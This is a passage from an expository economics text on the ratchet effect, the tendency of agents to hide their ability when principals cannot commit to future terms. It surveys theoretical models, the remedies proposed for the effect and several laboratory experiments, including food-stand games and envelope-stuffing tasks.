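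The single target lowers welfare by about $40,000 compared with the one-period scheme, a modest loss on a project that costs $9.4 million. This uses the regulator's measure of welfare, which counts the cost of raising money. A firm that knows it will face the same target whatever its type also has no decision to make about hiding its efficiency, so the regulator in effect gives up on learning anything in the first period.

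If the range is wide, the regulator may be able to sort firms into a few classes. Laffont and Tirole call this a partition equilibrium, in which neighboring types share a cost and the next group up shares a higher one. The regulator learns a firm's class but not its exact type. When the burden of effort is *ae*²/2, the costs of any two classes must be at least δ/*a* apart, which is $900,000 in the example, where *a* is 1. With full information, the costs of all types between 10 and 10.6 would span only $600,000, which leaves little room for a second class.

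Firms near the border between two classes determine the minimum distance between the classes' costs. A firm on the border is indifferent between the two classes, and a slightly less efficient firm has to prefer the one with the higher cost. By joining it, the less efficient firm saves more effort now than the border firm would, but it earns a smaller rent next period. The extra saving grows with the distance between the two costs and outweighs the lost rent only if that distance is at least δ/*a*. Laffont and Tirole also construct schemes in which the costs are too close together for classes to form, but firms still choose different costs.

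### How much depends on the assumptions

The proof uses a continuous range of types, but real firms might fall into a few recognizable kinds. With a finite number of types, separation is possible, but it becomes more extreme as the types get closer together. The table uses the same example, with δ at 0.9 and the types evenly spaced between 10 and 10.6. It shows the smallest cost difference, in millions of dollars, that separates neighboring types, and the resulting cost difference between the most and least efficient firms, which would always be 0.6 with full information.

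| Number of types | Smallest gap between neighbors | Spread from top to bottom |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| 4 | 0.81 | 2.43 |
| 11 | 0.87 | 8.73 |
| 61 | 0.90 | 53.73 |

With two types, the regulator can separate the firms while barely distorting effort, although it must still pay the efficient firm up front for the rent it gives up. With 61 types, the difference in cost would be several times the cost of the project. This is why Freixas and colleagues, who use only two types, find cases in which the efficient firm reveals itself, and Laffont and Tirole do not. The many-type version seems more realistic, because the efficiency of most real firms varies by small degrees.

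The assumption about commitment matters most. Freixas and colleagues point out that a planner who can commit always does at least as well as one who cannot, because the planner could commit to whatever they would have done anyway. They suggest that planners may not know this. A planner may also expect to learn about the firm in other ways, such as from inside information about effort. A binding plan would then have to specify a response to everything the planner might find out.

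Laffont and Tirole note that regulators who expect to be replaced have an added reason to settle for pooling, because they care less about what they would learn. A principal can also have partial commitment. *Turning the Ratchet* (2024) considers a principal who has many agents and hesitates to exploit one for fear that the others will stop revealing anything.

Both models also keep the firm's type fixed, so whatever the regulator learns in the first period still holds in the second. Laffont and Tirole found that separating the types is still worse for the regulator than a single target when the type usually changes very little, but they did not work out how much change would reverse this. *Dynamic Pricing with Limited Commitment* (2021) studies buyers whose private valuations change over time, and there too the ratchet effect depends on a positive correlation between early and late values.

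The proof depends on the firm's freedom to quit. If the firm had to stay, posing as slightly more efficient by ε would cost it δε next period, since it would be stuck with a target that its transfer did not cover. The slope of *U* would then only have to be at or above −δ, and a slope of exactly −δ would satisfy both conditions. The regulator could separate the types by paying each firm now exactly what revealing its efficiency will cost it later. Laffont and Tirole draw a similar contrast with Michael Spence's model of signaling, in which types can separate and the gain from passing for a neighboring type on one side equals the loss from passing for a neighboring type on the other.

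This part of the argument fits an electric utility less well than a contractor who can decline the next job, because the utility cannot easily stop serving its customers. The utility would still want compensation before revealing its efficiency, and a regulator short of money might prefer not to pay for that information.

### When neither side knows how hard the job is

In the models above, the firm knows its type from the start. In Bhaskar's model, neither side knows at first whether a new job is easy or hard. The worker can quit, and the employer cannot commit in advance to second-period terms. The worker chooses an effort, both sides see the result, and the employer then offers terms for the second period that leave the worker just willing to stay.

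Suppose a job is equally likely to be easy or hard. A worker who makes full effort succeeds 80 percent of the time if the job is easy and 60 percent if it is hard. A worker who makes no effort succeeds 40 percent of the time if it is easy and 20 percent if it is hard. The employer expects full effort, but the worker secretly makes none.

When a worker shirks but the employer assumes full effort, the two draw different conclusions from the result. If the worker fails, the employer puts the chance that the job is easy at 33 percent, while the worker puts it at 43 percent. If the worker succeeds, the employer's estimate is 57 percent and the worker's is 67 percent. Either way the employer is more pessimistic, so the worker earns a rent next period from having shirked.

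To prevent this, the employer has to make effort pay more today. Suppose the employer wants a moderate effort. A worker who does slightly less gains next period, so at that level the extra pay today for a bit more effort must more than compensate the worker for the exertion. But then the worker also gains by doing slightly more than the employer wants. The employer will conclude that the job is easier than it is and set harsh terms, and the worker will quit rather than accept them.

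Bhaskar concludes that the employer cannot induce any effort strictly between the minimum and the maximum in the first period. The argument has the same structure as Laffont and Tirole's proof, since the worker gains from one lie and can escape the consequences of the other by leaving. The employer can still obtain the minimum or the maximum, because the worker can then deviate in only one direction. Paying a risk-neutral worker the full value of the output does not help either when each contract covers only one period.

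Employers do get moderate effort from people in new jobs, so some assumption must fail in practice. The result requires a worker who can adjust effort finely but can only stay or leave, on terms that make staying barely worthwhile. Bhaskar shows that it can fail if the worker's other opportunities are uncertain enough, or if both sides sign a binding two-period contract. It can also fail if a floor under pay leaves the worker with a rent. The published version, Bhaskar and Roketskiy (2023), *The ratchet effect*, limits the claim to deterministic effort, meaning effort the worker does not choose at random.

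When pay has a floor, the ratchet effect is moderate. Bhaskar compares a worker who looks ahead with one who does not in three numerical examples, measuring effort from 0 to 1. When effort adds equally to the chance of success in easy and hard jobs, looking ahead lowers the effort that the employer chooses to induce from 0.76 to 0.69. When effort adds more in hard jobs, the induced effort falls from 0.55 to 0.48.

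When effort adds more in easy jobs, looking ahead to the second period raises the worker's first-period effort from 0.63 to 0.81. An employer who thinks the job is easy wants more effort in the second period and has to pay a larger rent to get it, so the worker works harder in the first period to make the job seem easy.

The two-period models may understate the problem in long relationships. Bhaskar and Mailath (2018), in *The Curse of Long Horizons*, extend the learning model to many periods, with a worker who either works or shirks and no minimum on pay. The incentives needed to prevent shirking grow at least in proportion to the length of the relationship. If the relationship is long enough, an employer who can offer only one-period contracts therefore finds it unprofitable to ask for high effort in every period.

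## Conditions that weaken the effect in theory

Laffont and Tirole showed that a regulator could avoid the ratchet effect if it could commit to offering the same terms in both periods. Some regulators come close by fixing prices for several years. Economists have also looked for remedies that don't require such a commitment. Each remedy weakens at least one of the four conditions behind the effect: the agent knows something that the principal does not, performance reveals it, the relationship continues, and the principal cannot commit to future terms.

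### Outside offers

The fast worker from the first example, who can make 100 pieces a day at 10 cents each, has little to fear from a rate cut if a factory across the road pays the same rate. *The Ratchet Effect and the Market for Secondhand Workers* (Kanemoto and Macleod, 1992) shows that competition for older workers lets firms use efficient piece rates. The worker may well stay, but the firm can no longer use the relationship to push pay down.

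In *The Ratchet Effect, the Market for Senior Workers, and Intertemporal Commitment*, a later labor market eliminates the ratchet effect even though firms do not share what they have learned about their workers. Rival firms do not need to know who is fast, probably because piece rates sort workers anyway. A rival that offers everyone 10 cents a piece will pay $10 a day only to someone who makes 100 pieces a day.

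Outside offers protect a fast worker only if the ability is useful elsewhere. If the worker is fast partly because of long practice on one factory's machines and could make only 80 pieces across the road, the manager can cut the rate to 8 cents without losing the worker. Outside offers also give no protection when the hidden fact is about the job. A worker who knows that a new machine is easy to run cannot sell that knowledge to a factory that doesn't have the machine. Robert Gibbons showed in 1987 that all piece-rate contracts are inefficient when the firm cannot observe how difficult the job is.

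Kanemoto and MacLeod think this difference may explain why piece rates are common in farm work and sales but less so in manufacturing. That is plausible, but the same pattern would arise because it is easier to tell who picked a basket of fruit or closed a sale than who made a car. Charness and colleagues tested the effect of competition more directly in the laboratory.

### Moving agents between jobs

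Transferring workers between jobs can weaken the ratchet effect when the employer does not know how productive each job is. In *Job Transfers and Incentives in Complex Organizations*, Ickes and Samuelson (1987) use this idea to explain why Soviet enterprises and the US military routinely transferred people, although each transfer wasted skills that were useful only in the old job. In their explanation, a worker in a very productive job keeps output low to hide how productive the job is. A worker who expects to be somewhere else next year has no reason to do this, because the harder target will fall on a successor.

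Suppose a worker who stays in the job makes 70 pieces a day to hide how good the machine is, while a newcomer working at full effort makes 85. The employer gains 15 pieces a day by moving people every year. If the newcomer can make only 60, the employer does better to leave people where they are and accept the hiding.

Transferring workers between jobs does little to stop them from hiding how fast they can work, because their personnel files usually move with them. Transfers may also give workers less reason to look after a machine or train the next person before they leave.

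### Judging agents against one another

In a single period, a principal with several agents benefits from comparing them, because comparison removes some of the luck from each agent's result. Meyer and Vickers (1997) show in *Performance Comparisons and Dynamic Incentives* that over several periods, comparison can either strengthen or weaken the ratchet effect, depending on what the agents have in common.

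Suppose a worker's output is the sum of effort, a lasting trait and luck, and that the trait and luck follow bell curves of equal width. The employer raises next year's target by its best estimate of the trait. With one worker, the employer attributes half of any surprise in output to the trait, so an extra unit of output raises the target by half a unit.

If ten workers use identical new machines, they share the lasting trait, which is the quality of the machine, but each has their own luck. The employer can average the ten results, so an extra unit from one worker raises that worker's target by only 1/11 of a unit. But if ten farm workers differ in ability and share the same weather, comparing them removes the effect of the weather. A worker who picks more than the others must be faster, so an extra unit raises that worker's target by 10/11 of a unit.

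Comparison therefore weakens the ratchet when all the agents share the hidden trait and strengthens it when they share the luck. Even when they share the trait, the workers may have a reason to hold back together. Each extra unit a worker produces on the identical machines raises the target of each of the ten workers by 1/11, or 10/11 in total. The group loses more from that unit than the worker who produces it, so workers who can enforce a limit on output have reason to discourage a fast colleague.

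### Patient parties and short contracts

A firm with one worker, one job and no rivals can't use any of these remedies. In *Dynamic contracting with limited commitment and the ratchet effect*, Gerardi and Maestri (2020) study what such a firm learns if the relationship can last forever, the firm can set terms for only one period at a time, and the worker can quit.

Suppose *q* units a month are worth 12√*q* dollars to the firm, so that 4 units are worth $24 and 9 units are worth $36. Each unit costs a slow worker $3 of effort and a fast worker $2. The most efficient output is 4 units for a slow worker and 9 for a fast one. A firm that knew the worker's type would pay a slow worker $12 and earn $12, or pay a fast worker $18 and earn $18. Gerardi and Maestri's model concerns quality rather than quantity, and it includes a fixed cost of coming to work, which this example leaves out.

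A firm that does not know whether a worker is fast can ask for 4 units and pay $12. Either type of worker will accept, and a fast worker keeps $4 a month as an information rent.

To learn a worker's type, the firm has to pay the fast worker in advance for the rent he will lose. If a dollar next month is worth 75 cents today, a rent of $4 a month forever is worth $16. The firm can offer $48 for 16 units to anyone who claims to be fast. A fast worker spends $32 of effort and keeps $16. A slow worker would spend $48 of effort, so he would gain nothing by lying. The 16 units are worth $48, so the firm breaks even that month and then earns $18 a month instead of $12.

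If a dollar next month is worth 95 cents today, the fast worker's rent is worth $80. To keep slow workers from taking the money and leaving, the firm would have to ask for 80 units and pay $240, but those units are worth only about $107. The firm would lose $133 now to gain $6 in every later month, which is worth $114 today.

Gerardi and Maestri prove that more gradual schemes don't help either when both sides are extremely patient. In that case, if the worker is unlikely enough to be fast, the firm offers everyone the same terms forever and learns nothing about the worker's speed. Otherwise it offers terms that only a fast worker will accept, and a slow worker quits at once. In the example, the dividing line is a two-thirds probability that the worker is fast, at which the firm earns $12 on average either way.

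A firm can remove the ratchet effect by offering terms that only a fast worker would accept, since a fast worker then gains nothing by imitating a slow one, but it loses the profitable work a slow worker would have done. Suppose there is a three-quarters chance that the worker is fast. The firm earns an average of $13.50 a month by offering $18 for 9 units, which a slow worker refuses. If it could commit to its future terms, it would offer a choice between 1 unit for $3 and 9 units for $19. A slow worker would then keep the job, a fast worker would have no reason to pretend to be slow, and the firm would earn an average of $15 a month.

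In Gerardi and Maestri's main model, a worker who refuses an offer leaves permanently. They also consider a version in which the firm can make another offer the next period. The worker can then hold out for better terms, because accepting bad ones once would mean never getting better ones. If both sides are patient, the firm can come arbitrarily close to the profit it would earn with commitment. This outcome is not guaranteed, because patience also makes many others possible in such a model, including worse ones.

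### Learning in bad times

The firm in that example faces the same conditions every month. In *Progressive Learning*, Acharya and Ortner (2017) let the value of the work rise and fall. They find that a principal who cannot commit may still learn the agent's type, mainly when that value is low.

The simplest version of the model has two periods. Suppose that a job takes effort the worker values at either $4 or $10, and that the firm thinks $10 is more likely. The work is worth $14 to the firm in good times and $8 in bad times. The second period counts twice as much as the first because it represents a longer stretch of time. In good times the firm pays $10 and both types of worker accept, so the firm doesn't learn which type it has.

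In bad times, the firm would not want to hire a worker whose cost is $10. A worker whose cost is $4 could earn $6 next period by posing as the expensive type if times are good, so to hire this worker now, the firm has to compensate them for giving that up. If the chance of good times is 25 percent, the expected loss is $1.50. This loss counts double, so the firm has to offer $4 plus $3, or $7. Only the cheap type accepts. The firm makes $1 and learns the worker's type.

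If the chance of good times is 75 percent, the firm has to offer $13. The expensive type would also accept that offer and then leave, so the firm cannot separate the two types. A worker will reveal his type for a small payment only when he expects to gain little from hiding it.

In the version without an end date, the firm can learn gradually over several downturns. Depending on the conditions, it either learns everything eventually or stops learning early. The order in which good and bad times arrive at the start can determine how much it learns, so two identical firms may end up with permanently different profits.

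Acharya and Ortner cite a 2016 finding by Edward Lazear and colleagues that workers became more productive after a recession, as the model predicts. This is weak support, because fear of losing a job in a recession would have the same effect. A principal who wants to learn this way also has to wait for a downturn.

### What a long horizon costs

A long relationship is especially costly in Bhaskar and Mailath's model, where neither side initially knows how hard the job is and shirking misleads the employer. One example is the job described earlier, which is equally likely to be easy or hard, with the same chances of success as before.

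If one more period follows, the reward for success has to be about 5 percent (1/21) larger than in a one-period job to offset the gain from shirking. Each further period adds at least another 1/21 of the one-period reward, so with 21 periods to come, the reward has to be at least twice as large.

This extra reward keeps growing even though both sides eventually learn how hard the job is. A larger reward in the second-to-last period gives the worker more to gain from entering that period with the employer mistaken about the job's difficulty, so the employer needs a larger reward in the period before, and so on back to the start. Larger rewards for success also make pay riskier, so a worker who dislikes risk must receive more on average to accept it.

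The employer can limit the cost by not asking for effort in some periods, because the worker profits from the employer's mistake only when the reward for success is large. The best pattern can be irregular. In one of Bhaskar and Mailath's numerical examples, where the worker has a new employer each period, the first employer asks for effort if the worker's career will last one, two or four periods, but not if it will last three or five.

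Outside offers can also reverse the result. Suppose success shows the worker's ability rather than the ease of the job, and other employers pay for ability. Shirking then makes the worker look less able and lowers outside offers, so career concerns can replace the ratchet effect. In the two-period version of the example, the worker gains by working hard if being known as able rather than less able makes the worker better off elsewhere by more than half the cost of effort.

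### When other agents are watching

A principal who cannot make binding promises may still keep a promise if breaking it would cost more than it saves. Carmichael and Macleod conclude that workers inevitably restrict output in a competitive environment, but that some firms facing less competition can use piece rates to win cooperation. According to Gerardi and Maestri, this result requires that new firms find it hard to enter the market. This is probably because a firm with no future profits has nothing to lose by cutting rates. Competition among producers may therefore worsen the ratchet effect, even though competition for workers may weaken it.

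In *Turning the Ratchet*, Mehmet Ekmekci, Lucas Maestri and Dong Wei study a firm that can commit to terms for only one period. If the firm breaks a promise to one worker, all the others see it and stop revealing information, so the firm has a reason to keep its promises.

Suppose Ana is a fast worker at the firm in the earlier example, where a dollar next month is worth 95 cents today. She can gain $4 a month forever by pretending to be slow, which is worth $80 today. Paying her $80 at once would again tempt slow workers to take the money and leave, so the firm instead asks her for 9 units a month and pays her $27. A slow worker would gain nothing from those terms, but Ana gains $9 a month. After eleven months and a smaller gain in the twelfth, she has received the equivalent of $80 upfront, and her pay falls to $18.

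By the second month the firm knows that Ana is fast. It could cut her pay to $18 at once and save rewards worth about $75, but Ben and Carla would then never reveal that they are fast. If the firm keeps its promise, it gains about $40 from each of them who reveals it. A fast worker who makes 9 units instead of 4 adds $2 a month to the total surplus, and the reward only replaces the rent that the worker would have kept anyway. If Ben reveals his speed in the second month and Carla in the third, the gains from both are worth about $78 in the second month, slightly more than the $75 the firm would save by cutting Ana's pay. The firm therefore has a reason to keep its promise to Ana, which it would not have if Ben were her only colleague.

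In the third month, the firm would owe Ana and Ben rewards worth about $144, and only Carla, worth $40, would be left to come forward, so the firm would break both promises. Ben foresees this and stays silent, and Ana stays silent too because nobody is left to protect her. Ekmekci and his co-authors find the same outcome for any fixed, finite group of agents who are patient enough, because some agent has to be the last to come forward and nothing protects that agent.

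The main model avoids this by assuming infinitely many agents, a small share of whom come forward in each period. Suppose one fast worker comes forward every month at a very large firm. In a typical month, the firm owes about $94 in rewards to eleven workers who came forward earlier. If it keeps its promises for another month, it also learns about a new worker. That is worth about $111, since the firm would earn $3 less in the first month but could then earn an extra $6 a month from that worker. Keeping the promises for one more month is always worth more than it costs, so the firm never breaks them.

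New arrivals can have the same effect in a firm of ordinary size. If workers in the model leave at a steady rate and others replace them, workers reveal their types whenever they would in an infinite group, and also in some cases where they would not. The firm gains little by exploiting a worker who will soon leave, but it still has a lot to learn from the replacements.

When all parties in the model are very patient, either every fast worker eventually comes forward or none ever does, depending on whether the information is worth more to the firm than it costs to get. In the example, knowing that a worker is fast is worth $6 a month to the firm, and the cheapest way of getting workers to reveal it costs the equivalent of about $5 a month, so every fast worker eventually comes forward. If each unit cost a fast worker $2.50 of effort instead of $2, the information would be worth only $2.40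 a month and would cost about $3.10, so no fast worker would come forward. Getting workers to reveal their speed is therefore easier when they differ more, even though fast workers then have more to gain by hiding it.

The best scheme makes workers who have just revealed that they are fast produce more than is efficient. If Ana makes 12 units for $36, she gains $12 a month, and the firm pays off what it owes her in about eight months instead of twelve. The three extra units take slightly more effort than they are worth, but the loss is only 43 cents a month. The firm also asks workers who have not revealed that they are fast for fewer than 4 units at first, which makes passing as slow less attractive.

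The model predicts that a capable worker's pay will jump and later decline. *Turning the Ratchet* cites as examples IT contractors, whose rates fall once a system only needs maintenance, and the cast of *The Simpsons*, who accepted a pay cut in 2011. Neither example is strong evidence, because maintaining a system is a different job from building it, and the actors took the cut to keep the show on the air.

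The mechanism works only if workers notice a broken promise and treat it as a warning. If an employer moves Ana to a new job with a lower rate, workers may not see that as a broken promise. Ekmekci and his co-authors suggest that firms can help by making it easier for employees to talk. But workers who talk can also agree to keep output low, which the ten workers with identical machines had good reason to do.

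### What each remedy costs

| Remedy | Condition it weakens | Cost or limit |
|---|---|---|
| Outside offers (Kanemoto and Macleod) | The relationship continues: the agent can leave for similar pay | The principal must match outside pay; no help if the hidden fact concerns the job |
| Job transfers (Ickes and Samuelson) | The relationship continues: the agent does not stay in the same job | Loss of skills specific to the job |
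| Comparing agents (Meyer and Vickers) | Performance reveals the type: one agent's result matters less | Makes the effect worse if agents share luck instead of the hidden trait |
| Paying in advance for information (Gerardi and Maestri) | The agent knows more than the principal: the principal buys the information | High early pay and overwork; fails when both sides are very patient |
| Offering terms that only able agents accept (Gerardi and Maestri) | The agent knows more than the principal: only one type remains | Loss of profitable work by less able agents |
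| Learning in bad times (Acharya and Ortner) | The relationship continues: its future is worth less to the agent | The principal must wait for a downturn, and learning may stop early |
| Asking for effort only in some periods (Bhaskar and Mailath) | The relationship continues: fewer later periods reward shirking now | Lost output in the other periods |
| Many agents who see broken promises (*Turning the Ratchet*) | The principal cannot commit: breaking a promise ends all further revelation | Temporary rewards and overwork; needs a steady supply of agents who have not yet revealed their type |

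## Laboratory experiments

Researchers can rarely tell whether a worker in a real job is hiding ability, but in a laboratory they can assign each participant's ability. One participant learns that making 100 units will cost 50 points, which represent effort, and another learns that it will cost 100 points. The participant who plays the employer learns neither number. If the more able participant makes only 50 units, the experimenter knows how many points that participant gave up.

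The experimenter also controls the other conditions behind the ratchet effect. Charness and colleagues argue that these conditions are hard to measure in real workplaces, and that cases in which only one of them changes are even harder to find. In a laboratory, the same people can play a one-stage game and then the same game with a second stage added. If they hold back only in the longer game, the reason is almost certainly what they expect to happen in the second stage.

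### Learning to hide

The earliest experiment, reported in Chaudhuri's *The Ratchet Principle in a Principal Agent Game with Unknown Costs* (1997), found that agents did little to hide low costs. It paired a principal with an agent whose costs were equally likely to be high or low. The principal set an output quota in each of two periods and could use what the first period revealed to set the second quota. Low-cost agents would have done better to act like high-cost ones, but they very often revealed their low costs. Principals often failed to demand more from the agents who did.

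Cardella and Depew point out that agents lose little by showing what they can do if principals seldom raise the quota. The principals in Chaudhuri's experiment did not reliably raise it after good results, so the experiment is weak evidence against the ratchet effect. Charness and colleagues also suspect that the game was too complicated and that participants had no familiar setting to help them make sense of it.

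Cooper, Kagel and colleagues (1999), in *Gaming against managers in incentive systems*, simplified the game to two decisions. A firm that knew its own productivity chose an output, and a planner who saw only the output then gave the firm an easy or a tough contract. Some participants were Chinese students, and others were managers in the Chinese textile industry who had dealt with planners at work. Each session ran for 36 games, and participants switched between firm and planner every six games.

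According to Fréchette (2014), in *Experimental Economics Across Subject Populations*, productive firms began by choosing the output that would have been best for them if the planner did not react to it. This reduced their earnings, because planners gave easier contracts to firms with low output. With experience, more of the productive firms imitated unproductive ones, but a sizable share still revealed that they were productive even in the last 12 games.

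Cooper and his co-authors also varied the pay. At the standard rate, a firm that pooled could expect about 30 yuan ($3.75) from a game, and at the higher rate it could expect 150 yuan. An associate professor earned 1,200 yuan a month at the time. Students at the higher rate hid their productivity more often at first, but by the end the two groups behaved alike.

The instructions used abstract terms in some sessions and described planners, firms, and easy and tough contracts in others. The realistic wording made almost no difference to students in the role of firms. It led managers in that role to hold back output more often, though only in the later games. As planners, managers who read the realistic wording distinguished more sharply between firms with high and low output. They probably recognized the situation from work.

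The two experiments differed in many ways, but their results probably differed mainly because Cooper's planners reacted to high output and Chaudhuri's principals often did not. Participants who had just played the planner may also have found it easier to predict how a planner would use the information.

### A food stand on campus

Charness and colleagues simplified the game further and gave it a setting that students would understand. A firm owns a food stand on a university campus and rents it to a worker for a week at a fee of 15 points. The worker keeps the takings and chooses whether to serve many customers or few. One worker in three is able, but the firm does not know which.

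An able worker who serves many customers takes in 100 points, pays the fee of 15 and loses 50 to effort, which leaves 35. One who serves few customers takes in 50, pays the same fee and loses 12.5 to effort, which leaves 22.5. If the game ended there, every able worker should serve many customers.

In the longer version, the firm sees how many customers the worker served and then rents out the stand for two more weeks, at a fee of either 30 or 66 points. Only an able worker can profit at the higher fee. An able worker earns 70 points over those two weeks at the lower fee and 34 at the higher fee.

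An able worker who serves many customers in the first week reveals their ability, pays the high fee afterwards and earns 35 + 34 = 69 points. One who serves few customers in the first week then pays the low fee and earns 22.5 + 70 = 92.5 points. Hiding ability therefore earns the worker 23.5 more points but reduces the firm's earnings by 36, from 66 to 30. Their combined earnings fall by 12.5 points because the able worker serves too few customers in the first week.

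If all able workers hide their ability, the firm learns nothing from low output and still thinks there is a one-in-three chance that its worker is able. A fee of 66 would then bring in 22 points on average, because two workers in three would refuse it, while a fee of 30 would bring in 30 points because everyone would accept it. The firm earns more on average from the low fee unless it thinks the chance is above 30/66, or about 45 percent.

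The participants were 159 students from engineering and business schools near Lyon, who played as firms or able workers. A computer played the less able workers, whose best choices were obvious. Each session had five rounds of the one-week game, then 20 rounds of the longer game, with new partners in every round.

In the one-week game, able workers chose low output about 4 percent of the time (3 of 70 choices). In the game with the two extra weeks, they chose it 61 percent of the time (171 of 280). Firms charged the high fee after 92.5 percent of high outputs and 12 percent of low ones. At these rates, an able worker could expect about 88 points from choosing low output and 72 from choosing high output, so low output was the better choice in practice as well as in theory.

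It is hard to explain the jump from 4 to 61 percent any other way. Short-sighted workers would have played both versions the same way, and workers hoping to earn a lower fee through a generous first week would have served more customers in the longer game.

The 280 choices came from only 14 people, however. Nine hid almost every time after the early rounds, four never hid, and one seemed to choose at random. The 61 percent figure therefore mostly reflects how many people understood the benefit of hiding, and a different 14 people could have produced quite a different figure.

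Morita and Mori (2020), in *A discount factor and the ratchet effect*, repeated the game with the same payoffs at Kansai University in Japan, again with 14 able workers. These workers chose low output only 37 percent of the time. The firms were a little more lenient, charging the high fee after 81 percent of high outputs, but low output was still worth about 89 points to an able worker, compared with 76 for high output.

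Morita and Mori suggest several reasons for the gap. Their students came from all fields, and those who rated their own mathematical ability highly hid more often. The Japanese students may also have cared more about the firm's earnings, and the two players together earn more when an able worker does not hide. Charness and colleagues found no clear link between hiding and school mathematics grades, but they had few workers to compare. Both experiments found a substantial ratchet effect, but its size seems to depend a good deal on who is playing.

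### Taking away the reasons to hide

Charness and colleagues also ran two versions with competition. In one, each worker had two firms, and both offered a fee for the last two weeks. In the other, each firm had two workers and could offer the stand to the other worker instead. The table compares average earnings per game in these versions and in the version without competition.

| | No competition | Two firms per worker | Two workers per firm |
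|---|---|---|---|
| Able workers' choices of high output in the first week | 38% | 100% | 88% |
| High fee after high output | 92.5% | 30% | 94% |
| High fee after low output | 12% | 5% | 46% |
| Able worker's earnings, in points | 80 | 104 | 44 |

With two firms per worker, nobody hid their ability in any of the 180 games, as Kanemoto and MacLeod's theory predicts. Firms still tried to charge the high fee after 30 percent of high outputs. The worker left in all 48 cases where a firm did this and its rival offered the low fee. Able workers had at least one low offer in 174 of the 180 games, so they rarely had to accept the high fee after revealing their ability.

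With two workers per firm, firms charged the high fee after high output as often as they did without competition, but able workers still chose high output 88 percent of the time. Hiding their ability now had a lower expected payoff than showing it. After seeing low output, firms offered the stand to the other worker first in 37 percent of cases and charged the high fee in 46 percent. If firms kept behaving this way, an able worker could expect about 62 points from hiding and about 69 from high output.

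The two kinds of competition had almost the same effect on output but opposite effects on pay. Able workers earned more than twice as much when firms competed for them as when workers competed for jobs. A principal could prevent the ratchet effect by making agents easy to replace, but the agents would be worse off than when they hid their ability.

Job rotation, like competition for jobs, should reduce what a worker gains by hiding information, at least when that information is about the job. Wei (2020), in *Can job rotation eliminate the Ratchet effect*, tested this and found that the ratchet effect was significantly smaller when workers knew in advance that they would change jobs.

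Wei also ran a version in which the principal could pay to rotate workers. In theory this should not have helped, presumably because a principal who has learned something useful would rather exploit it than pay to move the worker. But the ratchet effect shrank in this version too. Workers may have trusted principals to rotate them, or may have thought rotation likely enough to be worth the risk of working hard. If the result holds up, a principal may not need a binding rotation policy to reduce hiding.

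Morita and Mori weakened the relationship more directly by telling participants that the last two weeks might not take place. An able worker who hides their ability by choosing low output loses 12.5 points now and gains 36 later if those weeks take place, so hiding should be worthwhile when the chance of continuing is above 12.5/36, or about 35 percent. When the chance was 20 percent, able workers chose low output 5 percent of the time, as the theory predicts. But when it was 50 percent, they chose low output 4 percent of the time, although the theory predicts that all of them should.

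Morita and Mori suggest that risk-averse workers may have preferred a sure gain in the first week. The firms' behavior is another possible explanation. In the 50 percent version, firms charged the high fee after 72 percent of high outputs and also after 20 percent of low ones. Hiding therefore saved an able worker about 19 points on average instead of 36, and a one-in-two chance of saving 19 points is worth less than the 12.5 points a worker gave up by hiding. Workers therefore earned more by choosing high output, whether or not they realized it. Agents have less reason to hide than the theory assumes when a principal raises targets unreliably.

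### Stuffing envelopes

In the experiments detailed so far, participants chose an output from a short list and lost points for effort. Cardella and Depew instead had students at Texas Tech University do real work, stuffing and sealing fundraising letters that the alumni association later mailed. The students worked in a conference room set up as a small workplace, each behind a screen, for two 10-minute periods and earned 20 cents per envelope.

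Cardella and Depew could not assign ability in this setting, so they measured it in a comparison group of 42 students, whose pay stayed at 20 cents in both periods and who therefore had no reason to hold back. These students finished an average of 34.6 envelopes in the first period, with individual totals ranging from 17 to 54. The other students came from the same pool, so any shortfall in their average output could be attributed to the threat of a pay cut.

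Students were told that anyone who finished more than 29 envelopes in the first period would be paid only 10 cents per envelope in the second. About three quarters of the comparison group had exceeded 29. Someone who could make 35 envelopes in the first period and 45 in the second would earn $11.50 by working at full speed throughout, but $14.80 by stopping at 29 in the first period and working at full speed in the second.

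In two other versions, Cardella and Depew judged students in groups of seven. If four or more finished more than 29 envelopes, all seven had their pay cut. In one of these versions, the group could first talk for three minutes while the experimenter was out of the room.

| First period | Average envelopes | Made 29 or fewer | Made 28 or 29 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No threat of a cut | 34.6 | 24% | 2% |
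| Judged individually | 29.4 | 71% | 36% |
| Judged as a group | 33.5 | 29% | 10% |
| Judged as a group after talking | 31.7 | 53% | 37% |

Students whom the experimenters judged individually made 15 percent fewer envelopes than the comparison group. Many were clearly counting, since more than a third of them stopped at 28 or 29 envelopes and only one person in the comparison group did. About 29 percent went over the limit and took the pay cut.

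Judging students as a group almost eliminated the effect, and the small remaining difference could easily be due to chance. A typical group had one or two members who would not reach 30 envelopes at full speed, so at least two of the others had to slow down to protect everyone's pay. Each fast student did better if someone else slowed down instead, and most worked at full speed.

After three minutes of talking, output fell to 8 percent below that of the comparison group. The difference in averages is only borderline statistically significant, but the share of students who stopped at 28 or 29 rose to 37 percent, which is hard to attribute to chance. The students held back even though they worked behind screens and could not check whether the others had kept to any agreement. Factory workers can see each other's output and put pressure on a fast colleague, so they should find it easier to keep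 to an agreement to limit output.

Cardella and Depew recommend evaluating workers as a group where possible, especially when they have little contact with each other, as with remote workers. They also suggest group evaluation for regulated firms in the same industry, because antitrust law discourages these firms from agreeing to withhold innovations. Their advice looks less useful for an ordinary workshop, where people talk all day.

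### What missed practice costs

Students in the comparison group improved from about 35 envelopes in the first period to about 45 in the second. Some rearranged their materials, and others stuffed a whole stack of envelopes before sealing any. Students who stopped at 29 had less practice and less reason to look for a faster method.

The students whom the experimenters judged individually made an average of 39.8 envelopes in the second period, 11 percent fewer than the comparison group, although nobody had a reason to hold back anymore. Lower pay could explain part of this gap, since students who had exceeded 29 envelopes now earned only 10 cents per envelope. To check, Cardella and Depew paid another 51 students 20 cents per envelope in the first period and 10 cents in the second, regardless of how many they made. These students averaged 43.6 envelopes in the second period, only one fewer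 than the comparison group.

Even if every student in the individually judged group had been working for 10 cents, pay would explain only a small part of their shortfall. Cardella and Depew attribute a loss of at least 9 percent of later output to missed practice. The loss in the second period, about 5 envelopes per person, was nearly as large as the loss in the first.

In the experiment, holding back led to lower output later, but it is less clear why. Students who had deliberately worked slowly for 10 minutes may have stayed slower out of habit. Any loss of skill would also shrink with more practice, and a second period of 10 minutes is too short to show whether it did. The lasting loss of output could be close to zero in a simple task that people master in an hour, but in a job where workers keep finding better methods for years, it could be much larger than the output they hold back.

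### Small stakes, students and short games

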